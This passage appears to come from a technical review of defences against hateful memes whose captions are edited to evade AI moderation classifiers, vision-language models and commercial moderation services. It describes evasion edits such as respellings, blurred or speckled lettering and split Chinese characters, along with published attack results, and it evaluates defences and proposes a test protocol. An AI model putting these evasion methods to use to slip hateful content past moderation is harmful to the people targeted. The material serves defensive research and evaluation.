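| Defence and test | Challenge memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, average of nine alterations | −0.1 | −1.4 | −7.8 |
| Adversarial training, average of nine | 2.3 | 0.5 | −3.2 |
| Ensemble, average of nine | 2.5 | 0.9 | −2.3 |
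| Ensemble, one tiny added word | 6.4 | −3.3 | −1.4 |
| Ensemble, blurred lettering | 4.8 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| Ensemble, specks on the lettering | 4.4 | 2.6 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, newspaper-style dots | −0.3 | −2.1 | −4.9 |

On the challenge's memes, the ensemble improved results under every change to the lettering, but this probably isn't a gain in robustness. The extra training seems to have made a weak classifier better at judging these memes in general, edited or not. The tiny added word had lowered UNITER's score by only 0.1 points, yet the ensemble raised the score by 6.4 points. Blurring the lettering had even improved UNITER's score slightly.

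The ensemble looks more like a real defence on HarMeme, where it recovered 3.5 of the points lost to blurred lettering, though the score remained 7.7 points below its level on unedited memes. It also lost 3.3 points in the test with the tiny added word. Aggarwal and colleagues give no scores for ordinary memes with the defences in place, but this test is a fair stand-in because the word is so small that OCR may well have missed it. An operator would therefore give up about three points on ordinary memes to regain about the same on blurred ones, which is worthwhile only if blurred captions are common.

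Every defence lowered the average score on MAMI. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the images there were already too poor for training on altered examples to help. They report an average bit depth, the number of bits that store each pixel's colour, of 4.3 for MAMI, 9.5 for the challenge's memes and 43.9 for HarMeme. If image quality were the main reason, the defences should have helped most on HarMeme, but they helped more on the challenge's memes. Alternatively, training that improves a classifier scoring 64 may have had little to add on MAMI, where UNITER already scored 85.

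Neither method helped against the newspaper-style dots or the added word combined with specks over the whole picture. The ensemble also needs more compute because it runs two classifiers on every meme.

### Stronger OCR

Better OCR protects the transcript before any classifier receives it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to read text that people can make out but models often misread. In the first training stage, one copy of the model received the correct answer and a version of each picture altered to make the text easier to read, for example by rotating or resizing it. A second copy received only the original picture and learned to match the first copy's output. The next stage rewarded the model for finding text, transcribing it and answering questions about it. After this training, the model needs only one pass over the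 original picture.

Cao and colleagues tested it on questions about the text in 383 pictures. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 57.1%, compared with 45.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the other models they tried. Scores on ordinary OCR tests stayed about the same. The improvement was very uneven.

| Kind of text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7% | 82.9% |
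| Written in symbols | 0% | 68.6% |
| Handwritten | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Tiny | 60.0% | 57.1% |

Each kind has only 30 or 35 pictures, so the three small losses amount to one picture each. Low-contrast, stylised and tiny lettering are probably the closest to a redrawn ordinary caption, and the training didn't help with them. The training helped most with text hidden in unusual ways, which someone could also use in a meme.

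Nobody seems to have connected this model to a meme classifier. Even perfect OCR would preserve the misspelling in "love the way you smlel today", so this defence can help with degraded lettering and look-alike characters but not with typos or paraphrases. It also needs far more computing than a conventional OCR program for every picture a platform receives.

### Repairing the spelling

Text normalization rewrites a transcript in a standard form before the text encoder receives it. A simple version replaces decorative characters and digits with the letters they resemble, so "l0ve the way you sme11 today" becomes "love the way you smell today". A spell checker can then replace unknown words with the closest dictionary words.

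The case for normalizing plain text is strong. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists an experiment in which look-alike and invisible characters cut a hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. But much of that threat disappears in an uploaded meme, because invisible characters leave no pixels in the image and OCR already reads some look-alike letters as ordinary ones.

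Fixed rules also damage ordinary text other than prices. The 2 in "2day" stands for a sound rather than a similar-looking letter, so a rule that turns 2 into "z" would produce "zday".

A spell checker can hide an insult by correcting a misspelling to the wrong word. The string "smlel" is two single-character changes away from both "smell" and "smile". Choosing "smile" would turn the insult over the skunk into the compliment "love the way you smile today". A checker that counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one change would choose correctly here, but similar ties will occur with other words. A checker may also replace names, dialect and new slang, which aren't errors, and one with an old dictionary may replace the new insults that moderators need to find. An edit that produces another real word gives a spell checker nothing to correct.

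Chai and colleagues propose a broader defence, which averages a detector's scores over several versions of a text instead of trying to recover the original words. A language model rewrites the text several times with the same meaning, and the detector scores the input and all the rewrites. If an edited text scores 0.3 and four rewrites score 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85, the average is 0.68, and a platform with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. The method assumes that the rewrites keep the meaning and that the detector is usually right about ordinary wording. Their complete system, which also combines several detectors and trains them on edited text, improved accuracy under attack in detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

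They worked with plain text, and both assumptions are weaker for memes. A rewrite that keeps the meaning of the words can still lose the joke, as with the "Lettuce celebrate" pun. The language model would need the picture as well as the caption to preserve it. Meme classifiers also make many more errors on ordinary inputs than good text classifiers do. With four rewrites, the platform would have to run a language model and then score five versions of each meme.

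### Comparing several transcripts

A platform could score each meme with several transcripts, such as the output of two OCR programs and a spell-checked version, instead of relying on one corrected transcript. The scores below are invented.

| Transcript | Score |
|---|---|
| First OCR program: love the way you smlel today | 0.35 |
| Spell-checked: love the way you smell today | 0.80 |
| Second OCR program: love the way you smile today | 0.15 |
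| Average | 0.43 |
| Highest | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, averaging misses the meme because the two bad transcripts pull the average score below the threshold. Taking the highest score catches it, but also gives every harmless meme three chances to be wrongly flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless memes with each kind of transcript, the combined system wrongly flags between 5% and 15%, depending on how much the errors overlap. The operator can raise the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5%, but the system will then miss some of the hateful memes that the extra transcripts had caught.

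Platforms could also send a meme to a human moderator when the transcripts disagree. But OCR programs often fail on unaltered memes, as Kirk and colleagues found on Pinterest, so moderators would receive many harmless posts. Comparing transcripts is untested on memes with edited captions.

### Adding new examples without retraining

Every defence based on training becomes outdated when people invent new edits. Mei and colleagues offer a way to update a classifier without training it again. In addition to an ordinary classifier, their RGCL system can use a vote. It stores the fused embeddings of labelled memes in a database, finds the K stored memes most similar to a new one, and calculates

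score = sigmoid(y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + y_K s_K)

where s is the cosine similarity between the new meme and a stored one, and y is +1 if the stored meme is hateful and −1 if it is harmless. A score above 0.5 means that the hateful neighbours outweigh the harmless ones.

Suppose the three closest memes to a respelled skunk meme are one labelled mean, with a similarity of 0.7, and two labelled harmless, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting the harmless similarities from the mean one gives −0.4, the score is 0.40, and the system lets the meme through. A moderator then finds another copy with a similar respelling and adds it to the database as mean. If the new copy's similarity to the first is 0.95, it replaces the harmless meme at 0.5, the sum becomes 1.05, and the score rises to 0.74.

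Mei and colleagues tested how well new examples work on unfamiliar memes, but not on edited ones. They trained a model on HarMeme and then used it to classify the challenge's memes, with either HarMeme or the challenge's training memes as the database. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | Database | Hate-CLIPper | Hate-CLIPper with RGCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | HarMeme | 55.8 | 60.0 |
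| HarMeme | challenge memes | 54.4 | 66.6 |
| challenge memes | challenge memes | 84.6 | 86.7 |

Changing the database helped only the system trained with RGCL, raising its AUROC by 6.6 points, about a quarter of the gap to the version trained on the right memes. Relevant examples did not help Hate-CLIPper alone, so the method depends on an embedding that already separates hateful from harmless memes reasonably well.

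Recognising a respelled copy of a known meme may be easier than moving from pandemic jokes to hate in general, because the picture and most of the words stay the same. But this similarity is also a risk, because the harmless confounder with roses has the same caption as the skunk meme, and a new mean example could raise the confounder's score too. The database also can't help with the first copies of a new edit, which stay online until somebody reports them, and people have to confirm its labels.

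### How to test a defence

None of the published experiments measures what an operator would need to know before adopting one of these defences. A suitable test could use memes from research datasets and a private copy of the classifier.

1. Choose hateful and harmless memes that played no part in training the classifier or the defence, and include harmless ones with slang, dialect and joke misspellings.
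2. Redraw the captions of the hateful memes in the picture itself, using several kinds of edit, and keep at least one kind that the defence has never encountered.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the originals what each edited meme says and whether it attacks anyone. Discard the memes whose meaning most of them miss.
4. Run OCR again on the edited pictures, and pass them through the whole system, including any text removal or spelling repair.
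5. Set the threshold separately with and without the defence, so that each version flags the same share of unedited harmless memes, for example 5%.
6. Measure how many hateful memes each version catches before and after the edits.

The share of false alarms must be held fixed because any classifier can catch more edited memes by flagging more memes overall, as MemeBLIP2 did with typos.

The evasion rate is not enough on its own, because it counts only the hateful memes that a version of the classifier caught before the edit. Suppose two versions classify the same 1,000 hateful memes, and both have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

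| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the edits | 700 | 600 |
| Of those, still caught after the edits | 560 | 540 |
| Evasion rate | 20% | 10% |

The defence halves the evasion rate, but it detects 100 fewer memes in their original form and 20 fewer after the edits. The adapter's small relative drop has the same problem. A report on a defence should give the number of memes detected in both conditions as well as the evasion rate. The test also needs enough memes to distinguish between defences. With 300 detected memes and an evasion rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a two-point difference between two defences could easily be chance.

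The last round of the test should involve editors who know how the defence works. Editors who know that the system corrects misspellings will reword the caption instead, so a good result on typos will be weak evidence that the system can detect their memes. Each editor should get the same limited number of attempts, and the readability check should apply to every version they produce. For a system that learns from new examples, one group of editors can supply memes for the database and another can supply memes for the test. Otherwise the test measures only whether the system recognises edits that a moderator has already found.

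## Do newer vision-language models moderate edited memes more reliably?

Large vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, now detect unedited hateful memes somewhat better than CLIP-based classifiers if they are trained for the task. It is much less certain that they also handle edited captions better, because most of the tests on memes altered the whole image, and the most careful test of altered text used Chinese sentences without images.

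### How a vision-language model judges a meme

A language model processes text as a sequence of word pieces, each represented by a list of numbers. A vision-language model adds an image encoder, which produces a list of numbers for each small region of the picture, and a trained layer that converts these lists into the format used for words. The model then processes the picture regions and the words of a question as one sequence and predicts the next word of its reply.

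In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a meme is hateful and convert the scores it assigns to "yes" and "no" into a probability. If "yes" gets 1.2 and "no" gets 0.4, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(0.4 − 1.2)), or 69%. If an edited caption lowers the score for "yes" to 0.2, the probability falls to 45% and the answer becomes "no". A small edit can therefore flip a borderline decision by a vision-language model too.

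The main difference is that Hate-CLIPper's small network bases its decision on one embedding of the whole image and one of the transcript, so it can't recover any information those embeddings have lost. In a vision-language model, each word can interact with each region of the picture in every layer, and the model has learned from far more text than CLIP's text encoder. It may therefore be better at working out from the rest of the sentence that "smlel" means "smell".

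A platform can also give a vision-language model the meme image alone, with no transcript, as *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does. A redrawn misspelling then bypasses OCR and the tokenizer, and can affect the answer only through the image encoder. Other systems supply the transcript as well, so an edit can act through both inputs, as it does in MemeCLIP.

The image encoder is often CLIP or something close to it. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, uses a version of OpenAI's CLIP that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. The language model receives 576 lists of numbers from it, one for each square of 14 by 14 pixels, instead of a single embedding. The letters in the earlier 800-pixel-wide meme would shrink to about 17 pixels rather than 11, so more of their shape would survive. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, which Alibaba first trained to match images with texts, as OpenAI did with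 CLIP. It can take in images at close to their original size. OpenAI hasn't said what GPT-4o uses.

A larger language model can't make up for details that the image encoder misses. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in their errors, the fine-tuned models missed subtle visual details, and suggests a stronger image encoder as a remedy.

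### Explaining before deciding

A vision-language model can write an explanation before it answers, which a CLIP-based classifier can't do. This could help with an edited caption, because the model might write out the intended word and then judge the corrected message. But the model bases its answer partly on the explanation, so a misreading there can lead to a wrong answer.

On ordinary memes, asking a model to explain before it answers has usually made detection worse. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the challenge's memes, and it reached a macro-F1 of 75.2 when trained to answer directly and 70.9 when trained to explain first. In the ExPO-HM experiments, the same model fine-tuned on labels scored 78.1 on MAMI when it answered directly and 72.8 when it explained first.

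ExPO-HM is a training method meant to remove this penalty. It has three parts:

- The model learns from a policy manual that lists kinds of attack and the groups they target, much as a new human moderator would.
- It then practises by reinforcement learning. It writes several replies to each meme, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. It begins with the detailed categories and adds the simple question of whether the meme is hateful later.
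- Part of the reward depends on certainty. The model gains if its explanation leads to a confident correct answer and loses if it leads to a confident wrong one.

On the challenge's memes, reinforcement learning without these parts gave a macro-F1 of 74.5. Adding the manual raised it to 75.8, the ordering of tasks to 78.4 and the certainty reward to 81.1. The explanations also improved modestly, with people rating their helpfulness at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

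The certainty reward has the side effect of leaving ExPO-HM nearly certain on average even when it is wrong, which matters for edited memes. Mei and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and about 0.69 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. ExPO-HM's average entropy was 0.019 when it was right and 0.048 when it was wrong. A model that is 99% sure has an entropy of about 0.056, so both averages indicate near certainty, although Mei and colleagues describe them as clearly separated. If ExPO-HM misread an edited caption in its explanation, it would probably give the wrong answer confidently too, and a platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would miss the error. However, the measure covers only the step from explanation to answer. Generating several explanations for the same meme and checking whether they lead to the same answer might reveal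 more doubt.

Xu and colleagues' method, ProKDA, teaches explanation and classification separately. The model first learns to explain memes using background knowledge that GPT-4o compiled from Wikipedia, then learns to classify them directly, and finally trains further on the training memes it was least sure about. The final system classifies memes without explaining first, but it can still write an explanation on request.

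### How well the newest systems do on unedited memes

The table compares these systems with RGCL, the CLIP-based classifier trained on close counterexamples. The figures are accuracies in percent, except ExPO-HM's, which are macro-F1 scores. The two measures are usually close on these test sets because about half the memes in each are hateful (or misogynistic, in MAMI).

| System | What it builds on | Challenge memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
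|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCL | CLIP embeddings | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 78.6 | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| LMM-RGCL | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 82.1 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| ExPO-HM | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| ProKDA | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 83.5 | 83.1 | 80.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of a much larger model did no better than RGCL, so size alone didn't help. ProKDA beats RGCL by between four and five points on each dataset. Its lead over ExPO-HM on PrideMM could be chance, since the margin of error there is about 3.5 points.

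Results for models without special training depend heavily on the test setup. Mei and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.0% for GPT-4o on the challenge's memes, while *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* reports 76.6% using a different prompt and a larger test set. On PrideMM, Mei and colleagues report that GPT-4o had an accuracy of 58.0% and an F1 of 25.8. If that is the F1 for the hateful class, GPT-4o flagged only about 15% of the hateful memes. An evasion rate would be of little use in evaluating such a system, because most hateful memes would get through without any edit.

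The main experiments on ProKDA and ExPO-HM include no memes with edited captions, but ProKDA's errors suggest which edits might be a problem. Xu and colleagues found that it mostly failed on memes with no insulting word and no obvious target, where the attack comes only from the picture and words together. Rewording an openly insulting caption as a hint could turn a meme that ProKDA catches into one of this kind. A misspelling leaves the insult explicit, so it may be less of a problem if the image encoder captures the letters.

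Refusals are another complication. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of the ExPO-HM comparison because the company's server blocked over 30% of the requests, owing to the harmful content. In an evasion test, the result can depend on how researchers count these blocks. Suppose that a service receives 100 hateful memes, and editing their captions makes it block fewer of them:

| | Blocked | Flagged as hateful | Passed as harmless | Missed, if a block counts as a miss | Missed, if a block counts as a flag |
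|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 30 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Edited captions | 10 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The edits seem to improve detection with the first way of counting, but they double the number of misses with the second. A platform that sends blocked memes to a moderator should use the second.

### Two robustness tests on memes

LMM-RGCL applies RGCL's idea to a vision-language model in two stages. The model first learns to classify memes. Mei and colleagues then freeze it and train a small network on its final internal representation, using a contrastive loss like RGCL's. Both stages together take less than four hours on one GPU.

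*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports in its published abstract that its method was more robust "under adversarial attacks" than ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract doesn't specify the attacks or give the size of the difference. The comparison is between two ways of training the same kind of model, so it doesn't show that either would withstand edited captions better than a CLIP-based classifier.

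The earlier version has figures for a different difficulty, unfamiliar memes. Mei and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL with their method on the challenge's memes and tested it on HarMeme, where the trained classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.7% when the system instead used RGCL's voting method with labelled HarMeme examples as the database. A larger model therefore didn't solve the problem by itself, and most of the improvement came from the examples.

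*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* reports robustness figures for PATMD, a system that doesn't train the model. GPT-4o first writes down why a model might misjudge each labelled meme, for example by taking a joke literally. For a new meme, PATMD finds the two most similar labelled memes and adds GPT-4o's notes on them to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of InternVL3-14B, an open vision-language model, from 68.25% to 76.95% on 2,000 challenge memes.

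The researchers then scattered black and white specks over each whole picture. The plain model's accuracy fell by 0.5 points to 67.75% (10 fewer correct answers), and PATMD's fell by 1.4 points to 75.54% (28 fewer). Their macro-F1 scores fell by 0.5 and 1.7 points, respectively, while the three older classifiers in the *HateProof* experiments lost between 2.0 and 3.9 points of macro-F1 to heavy specks.

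This is a good sign for newer models, but the comparison isn't clean because the test memes and the scores before the change were different. PATMD also stores each meme's text separately from its picture, and if that text was the original transcript, the model didn't have to read the words through the specks. The only comparison on edited wording is in *Rainbow Noise*, where GPT-4.1 lost less accuracy than MemeCLIP but could still read the original words in the pictures.

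### Commercial moderation services

Many platforms buy moderation as a service instead of building their own detectors. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three such services, from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, while Amazon and Google disclose too little to tell what theirs are built on.

The researchers made seven simple changes to whole pictures, none of which requires any knowledge of the service. Four, such as blur and random noise, can vary in strength, and for these the researchers compared only versions that stayed similar enough to the original by a standard measure. The other three are fixed colour changes. In total, the researchers sent about 600,000 requests.

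The reported attack success rate is the share of initially flagged pictures that pass after the change. It resembles the evasion rate, but it is based on all the pictures the service flagged, whether or not people would consider them harmful. On 1,000 pornographic pictures, which all three services are meant to detect, the fixed changes succeeded between 0.8% and 44% of the time, depending on the service and the change.

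For memes, they tested only OpenAI's service, sending it 11,605 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge as images without transcripts. The service flagged 1,337 of them (11.5%), and each of the three fixed changes made between 182 and 287 of those (13.6% to 21.5%) pass.

These figures are not evasion rates for hateful memes. According to Alecci and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation lists hate and harassment as categories that the service checks only in text. For images, it covers sexual content, violence and self-harm. A meme sent only as an image therefore isn't checked for hate, so the 1,337 flags must come from the other categories. A meme showing a weapon, for instance, might be flagged for violence whether or not it attacks a group.

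The 11.5% isn't a detection rate for hate either, because the service wasn't checking these images for hate. If about 37.5% of the memes are hateful, as in the dataset as a whole, roughly 4,350 are, and the service passed more than two-thirds of those unaltered even if every flag was on a hateful meme. That doesn't show that it fails to recognise hate.

Alecci and colleagues took this limit into account for another dataset by keeping only the categories that the service can detect in images. For the memes, however, the experiment shows only that flags for violence, sexual content or self-harm are unstable when the colours change. Alecci and colleagues describe this as a weakness on content that requires reading the words together with the picture, but the experiment can't show that, since a flag for violence may depend on the picture alone. The colour changes also leave the letter shapes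 intact, so they aren't caption edits.

A platform could send the OCR transcript along with the image, but the service would check only the words for hate, so the platform would have the same problems as with any text-only classifier.

Alecci and colleagues also cite research from 2026 in which visually disguised text got past moderation systems.

### Altered characters in Chinese text

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested altered writing much more directly in *SinoGlyphBench*, although not on memes. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, so a writer can split one character into two that look much the same side by side. For example, 加 ("add") becomes 力口, roughly like writing "toclay" for "today" in English. A writer can also replace the parts with similar shapes from another script.

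The researchers took 980 short texts, some hostile or abusive and some not, and marked the words that determine the label, such as an insult or the name of a group. They altered only those words, only the other words, or both, and gave the original and altered versions to 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models that accept images also received the text as an image.

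Unlike the meme studies, this one tested whether people could still read the altered writing. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context and identified the original 99.1% of the time. The models' misreadings are therefore unlikely to come from illegible characters.

Over 176,916 comparisons, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts after the changes and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the others. They kept 75.7% of their correct decisions on the original text. The 24.3% flip rate overstates how often a harmful text would get through, because the models chose among four labels, and a text that moved from "hostile" to "abusive" counts as a lost decision even though a platform would flag it either way.

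The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only the important words changed, 81.6% when only the other words changed, and 68.3% when both changed. Because they lost almost a fifth of their correct decisions even when the important words stayed the same, the models seem to be affected by unusual writing as well as by lost evidence.

Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that the text might contain deliberately altered characters. The table shows the share of correct decisions the models kept on a smaller, more balanced set of 157 texts.

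| Input | Prompt | Characters split into parts | Parts replaced from other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ordinary | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text | with warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image | ordinary | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image | with warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning helped by only 1.0 to 1.5 points. Supplying the text as an image seemed to help with look-alike parts from other scripts but not with split characters, though the comparison is inexact because 12 models took the text and only 10 took the images.

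The images contained printed text in a standard font. Results for memes could be worse, because a caption over a busy photograph would be harder to read and its meaning would depend on the picture. But a picture can provide evidence of hate even when the caption is damaged. Chinese characters also allow changes that have no close counterpart in English, where splitting a letter rarely produces two real letters.

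Wang and colleagues asked each model to transcribe the text as it appeared, then write the intended message, then label it, and recorded the first step that went wrong. Depending on how strictly they compared the wording, the first error was in the transcription in 17% to 34% of cases, in the intended message in 10% to 15%, and in the label in 27% to 39%. Some of the labelling errors would have occurred without the disguise, since the models labelled only about 65% of the unaltered texts in the smaller set correctly. Even so, a model that recovers the intended message of a disguised text may still mislabel it, so better reading of edited captions would remove only some of the errors.
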